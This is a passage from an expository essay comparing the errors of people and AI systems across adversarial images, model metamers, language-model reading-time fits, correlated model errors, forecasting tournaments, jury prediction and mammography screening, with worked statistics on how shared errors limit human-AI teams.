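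They also built a set of 1,000 questions with fewer such clues, and models that weren't shown the image got only 5.2% right. Guessing would score much higher, so the selection probably favoured questions that models had already failed without the image. The low score therefore overstates how completely the new set prevents shortcuts.

### Small changes chosen to cause errors

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. To create one from a photograph, an attacker works out whether making each pixel a little brighter or darker would move a neural network's output towards a chosen wrong answer. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that helps. Each change has a tiny effect, but the effects add up across the 65,536 pixels of a 256 by 256 photograph. The result may look to a person like the original with faint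 noise, while the network confidently labels an elephant as a clock.

A random sample of ordinary photographs will almost never contain an adversarial example, a picture with tiny changes that make a network fail. A network could therefore match people's accuracy on a very large test even if such changes to almost any of the test's pictures would make it fail. Adversarial examples often cause errors in other networks too, including some with different designs or training data, which raises the question of whether they also fool people.

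The 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues suggested that image alterations that mislead networks sometimes also mislead people who see the picture only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether the effect remains when people can look for as long as they want. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side. For example, one version might push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the picture showed neither. Participants had to choose the version that looked more like a cat, or more like a truck.

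People's choices leaned in the same direction as the networks', even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. At that setting, people's choices matched the intended direction 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%), compared with 85.3% for a network that hadn't been used to create the alterations. Inattention could explain part of the difference between people and the network, but probably not most of it.

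When participants had to identify a single altered picture, they made relatively few mistakes, even with larger changes. So people and networks appear to be sensitive to some of the same subtle patterns, but these patterns rarely lead people to misidentify a picture.

Researchers have also tested whether people can predict a network's mistakes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people patterns of noise that a network had labeled as objects, and the participants often chose the network's label. Zhou and Firestone found similar agreement on other adversarial images, such as altered photographs, and took this as evidence that people and networks use some of the same features.

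Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed this, finding that the agreement was weak and varied widely across participants and images. Some of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and the few answers available. When they controlled for such factors, agreement dropped to near chance.

Even strong agreement on this task wouldn't support the prediction in step 4 that people would make the same mistakes, because a person can see why a network might choose a label without believing the label is correct.

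### Images that look the same only to a model

Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that affect a model much more than they affect people. A model can also fail to respond to a change that makes an image unrecognizable to people.

*Metamers* are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. People have them too. A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light, even though the two contain different wavelengths. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created metamers for networks and tested whether people could recognize them:

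1. They showed a network a photograph, such as one of a bear, and recorded the responses of its units at one stage of processing.
2. They started with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels until the network's responses at that stage almost matched those to the photograph. Later stages depend only on these responses, so they also matched, and the network labelled the new image "bear".
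3. They asked people to put the new image into one of 16 categories.

If a network ignores only differences that don't matter to people for recognizing objects, people should still recognize the bear. They usually could when the researchers matched an early stage, where a network still keeps most of the detail. But when the researchers matched one of the last stages, many of the images looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the study, including some trained on larger datasets. Three of the networks had ranked among the top four on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. Two networks that recognized spoken words gave similar results with sounds.

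Training networks to rely less on texture didn't make their metamers more recognizable. Training them on adversarial examples helped, but people still found metamers from the late stages much harder to recognize than ordinary photographs.

Other networks also tended to have trouble recognizing the metamers that people couldn't. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network, which is another reason systems with similar scores may respond differently to unusual inputs.

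A network's metamers are extremely unlikely to occur by accident, so they are little help in estimating how often it will fail in everyday use. The networks are also older image classifiers. Outsiders can't repeat the test on closed commercial models, because making metamers in this way requires access to a model's internal responses.

### When people and models face the same change

People use shortcuts and struggle with unfamiliar inputs too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people can answer badly written multiple-choice questions without the relevant knowledge, for instance because the right option is longer. People also do badly on strange pictures. The best models were more accurate than the average person on the unusual distortions in *LAION-C*.

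The reply is right that using shortcuts doesn't by itself distinguish models from people. But step 4 holds only if models and people fail on the same inputs, and most of these studies don't compare the two under the same change. For example, Gu and colleagues could give doctors the 175 medical questions without the images. If the doctors also got about 38% right, mostly on the same questions, GPT-5 may have relied on ordinary medical knowledge, such as which diseases are common. If they got only 20% right, GPT-5 must have used something the doctors didn't notice or didn't know.

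A fair comparison also has to consider what each solver is used to. A new hospital's X-rays may be unfamiliar to a network but routine for a radiologist who has worked in several hospitals. Researchers could test both on X-rays from a familiar hospital and an unfamiliar one, then compare how much accuracy each loses. Swapping the side markers on the X-rays would directly test whether either relies on them as a shortcut.

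People and networks are harder to compare fairly on adversarial examples, because an attacker can use a network's internal connections to find its weak points, and nobody can do this with a person's brain. People may have more such weaknesses than anyone has found. Veerabadran and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing people with a network that the attack hadn't targeted, though that network was probably still more like the targeted ones than people are. A fairer test would search for errors using only the answers that people and the model give, and make the same number of attempts on each.

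A model and people can lose the same amount of accuracy but make different errors, so researchers would also need to measure κ and misclassification agreement on the new items, and compare both with the agreement between people facing the same change. If the model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other through several different changes, it would be reasonable to expect it to fail as people do under similar changes, though a new kind of change would need its own test.

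## Whether greater accuracy or human data makes mistakes more human

The networks that shared few errors with people in 2020 were much weaker than today's models, so some of their strange mistakes may have come from that weakness. If so, a model's remaining mistakes should look more like people's as it improves. The opposite view is that a model can only surpass people by doing something they don't do, so its mistakes should become less human. Researchers have found evidence for both views.

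### The case for convergence

The simplest argument for convergence is that a good model stops missing clear items. The ones it still misses are ambiguous or badly labelled, and people miss those too. Suppose a person misses ten of 100 pictures, five because they are ambiguous and five through slips. An early model misses the same five ambiguous pictures and 25 others at random, so its κ with the person is about 0.2. A later model misses only the five ambiguous pictures. Its κ is 0.64, although it shares slightly fewer misses with the person than the early model.

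This works only if the items that good models still miss are the ambiguous ones. In Kelly and colleagues' benchmark of elementary tasks, the best models of 2026 still miscounted objects that most people counted correctly, though the benchmark can't show how common such failures are.

Language models also learn from human writing, including its misconceptions, and image classifiers learn from labels that people chose. But a label gives only the right answer, not which part of the picture a person used or how unsure they were. Networks trained on human labels still classified the cue-conflict pictures mostly by texture, while people used shape.

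Human writing contains more of people's reasoning, but language models are trained on far more of it than any person reads. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that a typical English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12. The language model Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed another reason for convergence. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. According to Goel and colleagues, Huh's team found that models' representations of images were becoming more like each other, and also more like language models' representations of text. If every strong learner ends up representing the world in much the same way, people's and models' representations should also be alike.

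The last step of that argument is weak. Models resemble each other partly because they share training data and methods with each other but not with brains. Systems with similar representations can also make different mistakes. One network in the earlier experiments matched the overall pattern of responses in monkeys' brains even though it classified objects by a small patch of pixels.

### Vision models beyond human accuracy

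Once a model uses every cue that people use, and uses each one as well as they do, it can improve in only two ways. It can apply those cues with fewer lapses, which needn't make its strategy less human, or it can find cues that people ignore or can't see. The argument that mistakes become less human as models improve depends on much of the improvement coming from new cues.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared vision models with three kinds of data from people and monkeys. As the models became more accurate, their agreement with the data first rose and then fell.

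| Compared with | Where agreement peaked |
|---|---|
| Responses of neurons in monkeys' IT cortex | A network with about 70% accuracy on ImageNet |
| Which parts of a picture those neurons respond to | TResNet, a network from 2020 |
| Which parts of a picture people consider useful | A ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples |

At the first peak, the network explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. For the other two comparisons, Linsley and colleagues used hundreds of models from a public library. They measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows for several objects in one picture. On this test, 111 models were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of the most accurate models, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons' responses only about as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

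The data on useful image regions came from ClickMe, an online game in which people highlight the parts of an image that would help someone else recognize an object. Linsley and colleagues measured how sensitive each model's answer was to every pixel, then correlated the result with a map of what people had highlighted. The best-matching model captured about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate models matched less well and often relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

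This is good evidence that high accuracy doesn't require the cues people use. It is weaker evidence about mistakes, because none of the three comparisons tested which pictures the models got wrong. Pixel sensitivity also depends on a network's design, so part of the decline may reflect how newer networks process images rather than which cues they use.

Linsley and colleagues note that models' error patterns had become more like people's as accuracy rose. On silhouettes the trend continued unevenly, and four of the 34 models that beat human accuracy also reached the human-human ceiling. Across all 45 models, Athreya and Malladi found a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and κ. More accurate models therefore tended to make more human-like errors, but in 37% of pairs of models the more accurate one had the lower κ. Some of those reversals will occur because unequal accuracy limits κ,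 as Klein and colleagues warn.

### Larger language models and reading times

Language models reached a similar turning point. The evidence comes from reading times, which aren't mistakes but do show how strongly readers expected each word, because people read predictable words faster. If a model gives a word probability p, the word's *surprisal* is

surprisal = −log₂ p.

A word's surprisal is 1 if its probability is one half and 6 if its probability is 1/64. If a model's predictions are like people's, people should take longer to read words with a higher surprisal.

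*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families against two sets of human reading times. The largest model had about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. One set of reading times came from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story, and the other came from the eye movements of ten people reading newspaper editorials.

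Oh and Schuler first predicted reading times from simple features such as word length, then added a model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved. In every model family and on both datasets, the smallest model improved the prediction most, and each larger one improved it less. The larger models were better at predicting the next word, but their surprisal increasingly underestimated how long people spend on nouns and adjectives, especially names.

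Training data seem to matter more than model size. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models fit human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training text and fit them less well with further training.

Oh and Linzen argue that differences in memory between models and people explain the reading times. A model trained on text that says where Elvis Presley was born will predict "Tupelo" at the end of a sentence about his birthplace, while many readers won't. Unlike people, models also keep an exact record of the earlier words in a text, which can prevent a typically human mistake. People often accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because they lose track of which noun the verb belongs to, but language models make this kind of error much less often. Most of the evidence that memory explains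 the reading times is still correlational, though, and Oh and Linzen call for experiments that also test what each reader knows.

### Human-like predictions inside larger models

The reading-time trend has since partly reversed. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers had taken its predictions only from the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) turned the output of each intermediate layer directly into word probabilities for 21 models and compared them with 15 sets of reading and brain data. When they used each model's best layer, larger models generally fit the human data as well as smaller ones or better.

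Larger models have more layers, and so more chances for one of them to fit well by luck, but luck can't explain the whole result. In the larger models, typically around 80% of the layers beat the best last layer in the same family, at least with the simpler of two methods for reading out probabilities. The reversal had exceptions, since larger models still did worse in several languages other than English and on one set of times from a task in which people choose between two possible next words.

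Larger models represent each word with more numbers, which gives a statistical analysis more variables to predict with. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025), however, reports that larger models' representations predict reading times and brain scans more poorly than smaller models' do after controlling for this advantage.

A simpler explanation for both the decline and the reversal may be that models fit reading times best when their predictions are close to those based only on how often short sequences of words occur. Michaelov and Levy (2026) found this pattern in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. Models learn such short sequences early in training and use more of the context later, which is consistent with the peak at two billion tokens. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that the predictions of early layers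 are also the closest to predictions from pairs of words.

A large model may therefore contain a simpler predictor that behaves more like a human reader. But the model's answers come from its last layer, so the simpler predictor doesn't make the model's mistakes more human.

The trend also depends on what researchers measure. The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is related to the word's meaning. Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, found that after the first two billion tokens of training, further training improved models' predictions of the N400 but worsened their predictions of reading times. Larger models showed the same pattern. Reading times may depend more on familiar sequences of words, and the N400 more on meaning.

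### Models that make each other's mistakes

The evidence that models are becoming more like each other is more consistent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
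|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When two AI models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. Kim and colleagues' statistical model of HELM results implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies would match on about 60% of the questions both got wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points.

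Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are tempting to everyone. Liu and colleagues' results on students' exam answers imply that two students who missed the same four-option question would give the same wrong answer a little over 40% of the time. The HELM models agreed more often than that, but the comparison is rough because the questions were different.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend with accuracy. Where the key is wrong, good models tend to agree on the true answer, and the test counts this as a shared error. As models improve, these cases make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

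Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, their variant of κ that scores the answers themselves. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend, but this doesn't rule out errors in the answer key as an explanation.

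Models can become more like each other without becoming more like people. On the Vietnamese school exams, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5 largely agreed about which exams were hard, but neither agreed much with the candidates.

### When several models agree

People often check an answer by asking a second model. If models made independent mistakes, this would be a strong check. Suppose each model gets 80% of four-option questions right and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. Three models will all give the right answer on 51.2% of questions and the same wrong answer on less than 0.1%. When all three agree, they are right 99.8% of the time.

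Now suppose that 2.2% of the questions lead every model to the same wrong answer, and that the models' answers to the rest are independent. Each model still gets 80% of all the questions right. I chose 2.2% so that when two models are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time, as on HELM.

| Number of models, all agreeing | Chance they are right if independent | Chance they are right with traps |
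|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 86% |

With three models, the risk that a unanimous answer is wrong rises from about 1 in 580 to 1 in 25. A unanimous answer from ten models is even more likely to be wrong, because ten models rarely all get an ordinary question right but always agree on a trap. A real panel would probably do better, since real questions don't divide cleanly into ordinary questions and traps, and many are easy enough for ten good models to all get right, but adding models still can't correct a mistake that they all make.

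The same problem affects models that grade other models. A grader without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine graders, models that made mistakes more like the grader's got higher marks, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy.

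### Training models to respond as people do

If accuracy doesn't reliably make mistakes more human, researchers can train for human-like behaviour directly. Fel and colleagues (2022) did this with maps like those from ClickMe. Their method, harmonization, trains a network to classify pictures correctly and penalizes it when the pixels that affect its answer differ from the regions people marked. They found that this also improved accuracy. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonized networks responded to adversarial attacks in a more human-like way and better predicted the activity of neurons in IT cortex.

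Peterson and colleagues (2019) changed the labels instead. They asked about 50 people to classify each of 10,000 small photographs and trained networks on the full spread of answers. Training minimizes the average of

loss = −Σ q log p,

where q is the share of people who chose an answer, p is the probability the network gives it, and the sum runs over all the answers. The loss is lowest when p equals q. If 70% of people call a picture a cat and 30% call it a dog, the network should learn to be just as divided.

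These networks were more accurate on pictures unlike their training data and harder to fool with adversarial changes. Their uncertainty became more like people's, but that doesn't mean they made the same mistakes as people. A network that always gives its most likely answer would still call the picture a cat, just as it would if it had been trained on the single label "cat". It would learn a human mistake only from pictures that most people get wrong.

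Other methods limit a language model in ways that resemble human limits. Oh and Linzen describe studies in which models fit human reading times better when they could use only a few recent words or gave recent words more weight. Such limits generally make the model worse at predicting the next word.

Another method, *temperature scaling*, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. The scaling also improved the fit to reading times, but it leaves the most likely word unchanged, so a model that always picks that word makes the same mistakes as before.

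The chess program Maia, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives up much more accuracy. It predicts the move a person would play, whereas most chess programs look for the best move. Its developers trained nine versions, each on online games between players of a different strength. The best version predicted about 52% of people's moves, compared with at most 46% for the conventional programs they tested. Each version best predicted the moves of players near the level it was trained on.

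Maia is far weaker than the best chess programs, as expected of a program that imitates amateurs, but it may still play better than those amateurs. If players blunder in different ways, the most common move in a position will often be a sound one. A program that always chooses the most common move will therefore repeat mistakes that many players share but avoid those that only a few make.

Binz and colleagues applied the same idea to psychology in 2025. They built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on more than ten million choices people made in 160 experiments. The training rewards Centaur for predicting what a participant chose, whether or not that choice was correct, so counting its correct answers doesn't measure its success. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, acknowledges that Centaur predicted individual choices better than existing cognitive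 models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

The commentary's main objection is that good predictions don't amount to a theory of how people choose, which is also the problem with step 3. Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. Jeffrey Bowers and other critics reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven.

Other critics replaced a task's instructions with an unrelated command, such as to always choose a particular option. Centaur often kept predicting what the original participants had chosen, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the answers without fully using the instructions.

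In Binz and colleagues' original results, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants and did well on tasks that weren't in its training data, so it hadn't just memorized answers. They also present it as a tool for finding theories. In one example, they looked for choices that Centaur could predict but a simple theory couldn't, and used them to improve the theory. The new version, in which people combine several rules of thumb, explained the data better than the earlier candidates. The evidence for this theory is how well it fits people's choices, and Centaur's own way of predicting them could be quite different.

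## Forecasting, expert judgement and joint decisions

How much a person and an AI system can help each other on the same case depends on how far their errors overlap. Researchers can measure this overlap in forecasting, jury selection and cancer screening, where some systems now match or beat people.

### What shared errors cost a pair

Suppose two solvers each miss a share q of the items. Rearranging the definition of κ gives the share that both miss:

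both miss = q² + κq(1 − q).

If two predictors each miss 10% of the items, they both miss 1% when their errors are independent, about 5% when κ (the agreement between their errors beyond chance) is 0.44, and 10% when κ is 1. If their error rates differ, at q1 and q2, the share of items both miss is q1·q2 + κ(q1(1 − q2) + q2(1 − q1)) / 2.

A pair can't correct a mistake that both members make. When only one of them is wrong about a yes-or-no question, they disagree, and someone has to choose an answer. The table shows the pair's final accuracy if that person tosses a coin, chooses correctly three times in four, or always chooses correctly. Each member alone is right 90% of the time.

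| κ | Items they disagree on | Coin toss | Correct three times in four | Always correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 90% | 94.5% | 99% |
| 0.44 | 10% | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If a coin toss settles disagreements, the pair does no better than either solver alone, however different their errors are. If the person picks correctly in only 40% of disagreements, making more different errors lowers the pair's accuracy, from 89% when κ is 0.44 to 88.2% when κ is 0.

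Forecasters have another option, which is to average their numbers without deciding who is right. Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and have the same error variance (the average squared error). If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average of the two forecasts keeps this fraction of the variance:

(1 + ρ) / 2.

Averaging two unbiased, equally accurate forecasts halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger analysed combined forecasts in 1969, including combinations that give the better forecast more weight.

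Averaging forecasts with a less accurate partner can help more than averaging with an equally accurate one, if the less accurate partner's errors are less correlated with the forecaster's own. If a forecaster's error variance is 1, averaging with an equally accurate partner reduces it only to 0.95 when their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging with a partner who has twice the error variance but uncorrelated errors reduces it to (1 + 2) / 4 = 0.75. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about teams of models. However, averaging can't remove a bias that both forecasters share.

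### Professional forecasters and bots

Metaculus is a website where people and AI bots forecast future events, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In some of its tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, competes against a team of the ten best bots. The Pros led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. On questions from May to August 2026, they led by only 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). That lead was tiny compared with the variation between questions, so it was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

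The spring 2026 round, which was nearly as close, has more detailed results. Metaculus reports that the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions. If each team had been equally likely to win any question, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The bots nearly made up the difference because they won many of their questions by larger margins. The Pros were usually a little better than the bots and sometimes much worse, so the two teams had different patterns of errors despite similar average scores.

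The bots were also ahead on the 21 questions that asked for a number on a continuous scale, but behind on the 63 yes-or-no questions and the nine multiple-choice ones. These are small samples, as Metaculus warns. Neither report gives the correlation between the two teams' errors, so we can't calculate how much a combined team would gain.

In the spring, teams of two to ten bots did somewhat better than the best bot alone, but larger teams did worse. One reason is that the larger teams included weaker bots. Another is that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, as Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026).

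Bots have also likely caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. It gives an example in which superforecasters correctly kept their forecasts almost unchanged because the Federal Reserve had given no signal. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. One example from an interested party is weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, the bots' mistakes would resemble the market's more than the superforecasters'.

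AI systems that match people's accuracy on these questions may also not match it on other kinds. The open problems listed in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) include conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### How far people's and models' forecasting errors agree

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) measured the correlation between people's errors and a language model's. It was 0.963 on questions from ForecastBench and 0.216 on forecasts of the effect sizes found in 43 social science experiments.

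The first figure is hard to trust. People's average squared error on the ForecastBench questions was 0.514, but someone who answered 50% every time would have an error of only 0.25. That suggests either a mistake in the data or a very unusual selection of questions.

Yes-or-no questions also raise error correlations. Suppose two forecasters both give heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin. Each is off by 50 percentage points in the same direction every time, so the correlation between their errors is 1, although neither has made a mistake. Part of any such correlation therefore comes from events nobody could have predicted. This also applies to the correlation of 0.77 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports between the errors of three older models on Metaculus questions.

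Spiro also compared the models with the human crowd by topic. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes" on the same topics as people did (r = 0.87). Spiro suggests that the models inherited these biases from human writing. But the comparison covered only five topics, and on later questions the correlation was −0.28. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

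The social science forecasts are better evidence about combining people and models. People's average squared error was 0.0104 and the model's was 0.0285. If neither was biased, a simple average of the two would have an error of about 0.0116, slightly more than people's error alone. Giving people's forecasts about 79% of the weight would lower the error to about 0.0090.

In practice, the model added less than that. Byun and Wilder first corrected for systematic faults in people's forecasts, which halved their error to 0.0052. Adding the model's forecasts, with a cautious rule, lowered the error by only another 3%. When the researchers told the model to take a contrarian view, its errors became negatively correlated with people's. Although the model's own error rose to 0.0351, the combined error was 6% lower than people's alone, which was still a small gain. This was the only one of the 12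 combinations of prompt and task they tried that made the correlation negative.

### Predicting reoffending and verdicts

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, with people they recruited online. Both were right roughly two-thirds of the time. That raised doubts about whether the score was worth using, though it could still have added to people's judgement if it was wrong about different defendants than they were. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only about 11% of defendants.

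A more recent study of jury selection reports the overlap. American lawyers sometimes hire consultants to predict which side a potential juror will favour. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) had mock jurors fill in a questionnaire and then decide a wrongful-termination case. Three consultants predicted each juror's verdict from the questionnaire and took a majority vote. A random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, made its own predictions. The table shows the results for 137 jurors that the program hadn't seen before.

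| | Consultants right | Consultants wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Random forest right** | 91 | 21 |
| **Random forest wrong** | 4 | 21 |

The program was right about 82% of the jurors and the consultants about 69%. The program shared 21 of its 25 errors with the consultants, when independent errors would have produced about eight shared ones, although Murthy and colleagues emphasize how the two sets of errors differed. These counts give a κ of 0.52, and the maximum possible given the gap in accuracy was 0.67. A second program, which classified each juror by the most similar jurors in its data, had a κ of about 0.36.

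The consultants' κ with each other was 0.76. It isn't strictly comparable, because it corrects the agreement between their predictions for chance slightly differently, but it suggests the consultants resembled each other more than either program resembled them.

Some of the shared errors probably occurred because a few jurors gave questionnaire answers that pointed to one side and then voted for the other. Any sensible prediction from those answers would have been wrong.

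A lawyer with both sets of predictions would do best to follow the program. The program and the consultants disagreed on 25 cases, and overruling the program in exactly the right four would raise the number of correct predictions from 112 to 116. But she would have to identify those four, and each time she overruled the program wrongly, she would lose a correct prediction.

The program had one advantage in the comparison, because it had learned from the verdicts of 273 other mock jurors in the same case. The consultants had no such feedback, and getting it for a real trial would require running a mock trial first.

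### Cancers that radiologists and AI miss

Breast cancer screening has clearer outcomes, because later tests show which women had cancer. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examined mammograms from South Korean women who had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other.

| | Radiologists found the cancer | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
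| **AI found it** | 205 | 66 |
| **AI missed it** | 38 | 145 |

AI found 60% of the 454 cancers and the radiologists found 54%. Together they found 68%, so each caught some that the other missed. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 85 cancers instead of 145, and together they would have found 81%. Cohen's κ for their agreement on which cancers they found was about 0.54. Some of the 145 were probably invisible on the mammogram. Doctors had used other methods, such as ultrasound or MRI, to find the cancers that radiologists missed.

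*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports that AI failed to locate 13 malignant lesions, 4% of the total, and that the median human error rate on those lesions was 63%. They were hard for people too, although more than a third of the readers located the typical one.

Cancers that only AI misses seem to be smaller than those that only people miss. van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, asked 14 radiologists to examine 26 such cases. The cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. The radiologists also judged more of the human-missed cancers to be very visible in retrospect (26% compared with 17%), which would fit lapses of attention, though the sample is too small to be sure. A cancer counted as human-missed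 if just one earlier reader had missed it and AI had flagged it, so some of these cases may have been easy for most radiologists.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a larger study of 1,097 cancers. Yee, a journalist at the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the features linked to AI's misses included dense breast tissue, unusual locations and distorted tissue structure. Dense tissue also hides tumours from radiologists, so not all of these weaknesses are unique to AI.

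AI can still find cancers that screening has missed. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* describes an algorithm that correctly located up to a third of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. To correct those misses in practice, radiologists would have to believe the algorithm and clinics would have to accept its false alarms.

Different errors can increase false alarms. Suppose a clinic calls a woman back for more tests whenever either the radiologist or AI flags her mammogram, and each wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. The clinic will call back 19% of healthy women if the false alarms are independent and about 15% if κ is 0.44. Requiring both to flag the mammogram would reduce false alarms, but the clinic would then miss a cancer whenever either of them missed it.

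In a randomized trial of 105,934 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with the usual reading by two radiologists (HealthDay, 2026). That is a difference of about 11 women in a group of 53,000. The trial established that AI support was not meaningfully worse, which a clinic needs to know before replacing a reader. But because it tested the complete screening procedure rather than separate readings, it doesn't show which cancers the AI or the radiologists would have missed alone.

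### Knowing when to defer

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This would not happen if people could always tell which answer was better. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than AI, and worse than AI alone when AI was more accurate. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust AI's answer.

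Byun and Wilder show that the problem remains even for a perfectly rational person. If she knew exactly how AI's forecasts related to the truth and to her own forecasts, she could gain from any information that AI had and she lacked. Usually she doesn't know this. Suppose she wants a rule for using AI that is guaranteed to make her forecasts better on average, whatever AI's true quality within some plausible range. When their errors are positively correlated, such a rule exists only if

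γ < δ · n.

Here γ is the largest covariance she thinks their errors might have, δ is the smallest covariance that AI's forecasts might have with the truth, and n is the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is error. If n is 20%, γ has to be less than a fifth of δ. The more accurate she is, the smaller γ has to be relative to δ. If their errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, it's enough for her to know that AI's forecasts have at least some minimum covariance with the truth.

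Some combinations of people and AI perform better than either alone. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), six radiologists assessed mammograms with and without AI. The scores are averages over the diagnostic categories, and both misses and false alarms lower them.

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with 6–10 years' experience | 46.1% | 56.4% |
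| Radiologists with over 10 years' experience | 51.1% | 55.0% |
| AI | 52.9% | – |

Both groups did better with AI than AI did alone. There were so few radiologists, though, that we can't tell how common this is, and the less experienced group's higher score with AI may be due to chance. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that AI assistance also improved people's forecasts, even when the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. That study didn't isolate the reason. The assistant's forecasts may have contained useful information, or talking to it may have made people think longer.

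### What a human check catches

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied how radiologists review another reader's marks. The first reader, either AI or one of five radiologists, marked suspicious areas on mammograms from 220 women. Four other radiologists then reviewed the marks and could accept them, remove them or add new ones. For half of the mammograms, they knew whether the first reader was AI or a person.

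The table combines both kinds of first reader and counts each breast separately.

| First reader's result | Cases | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Found cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 55 (6%) |

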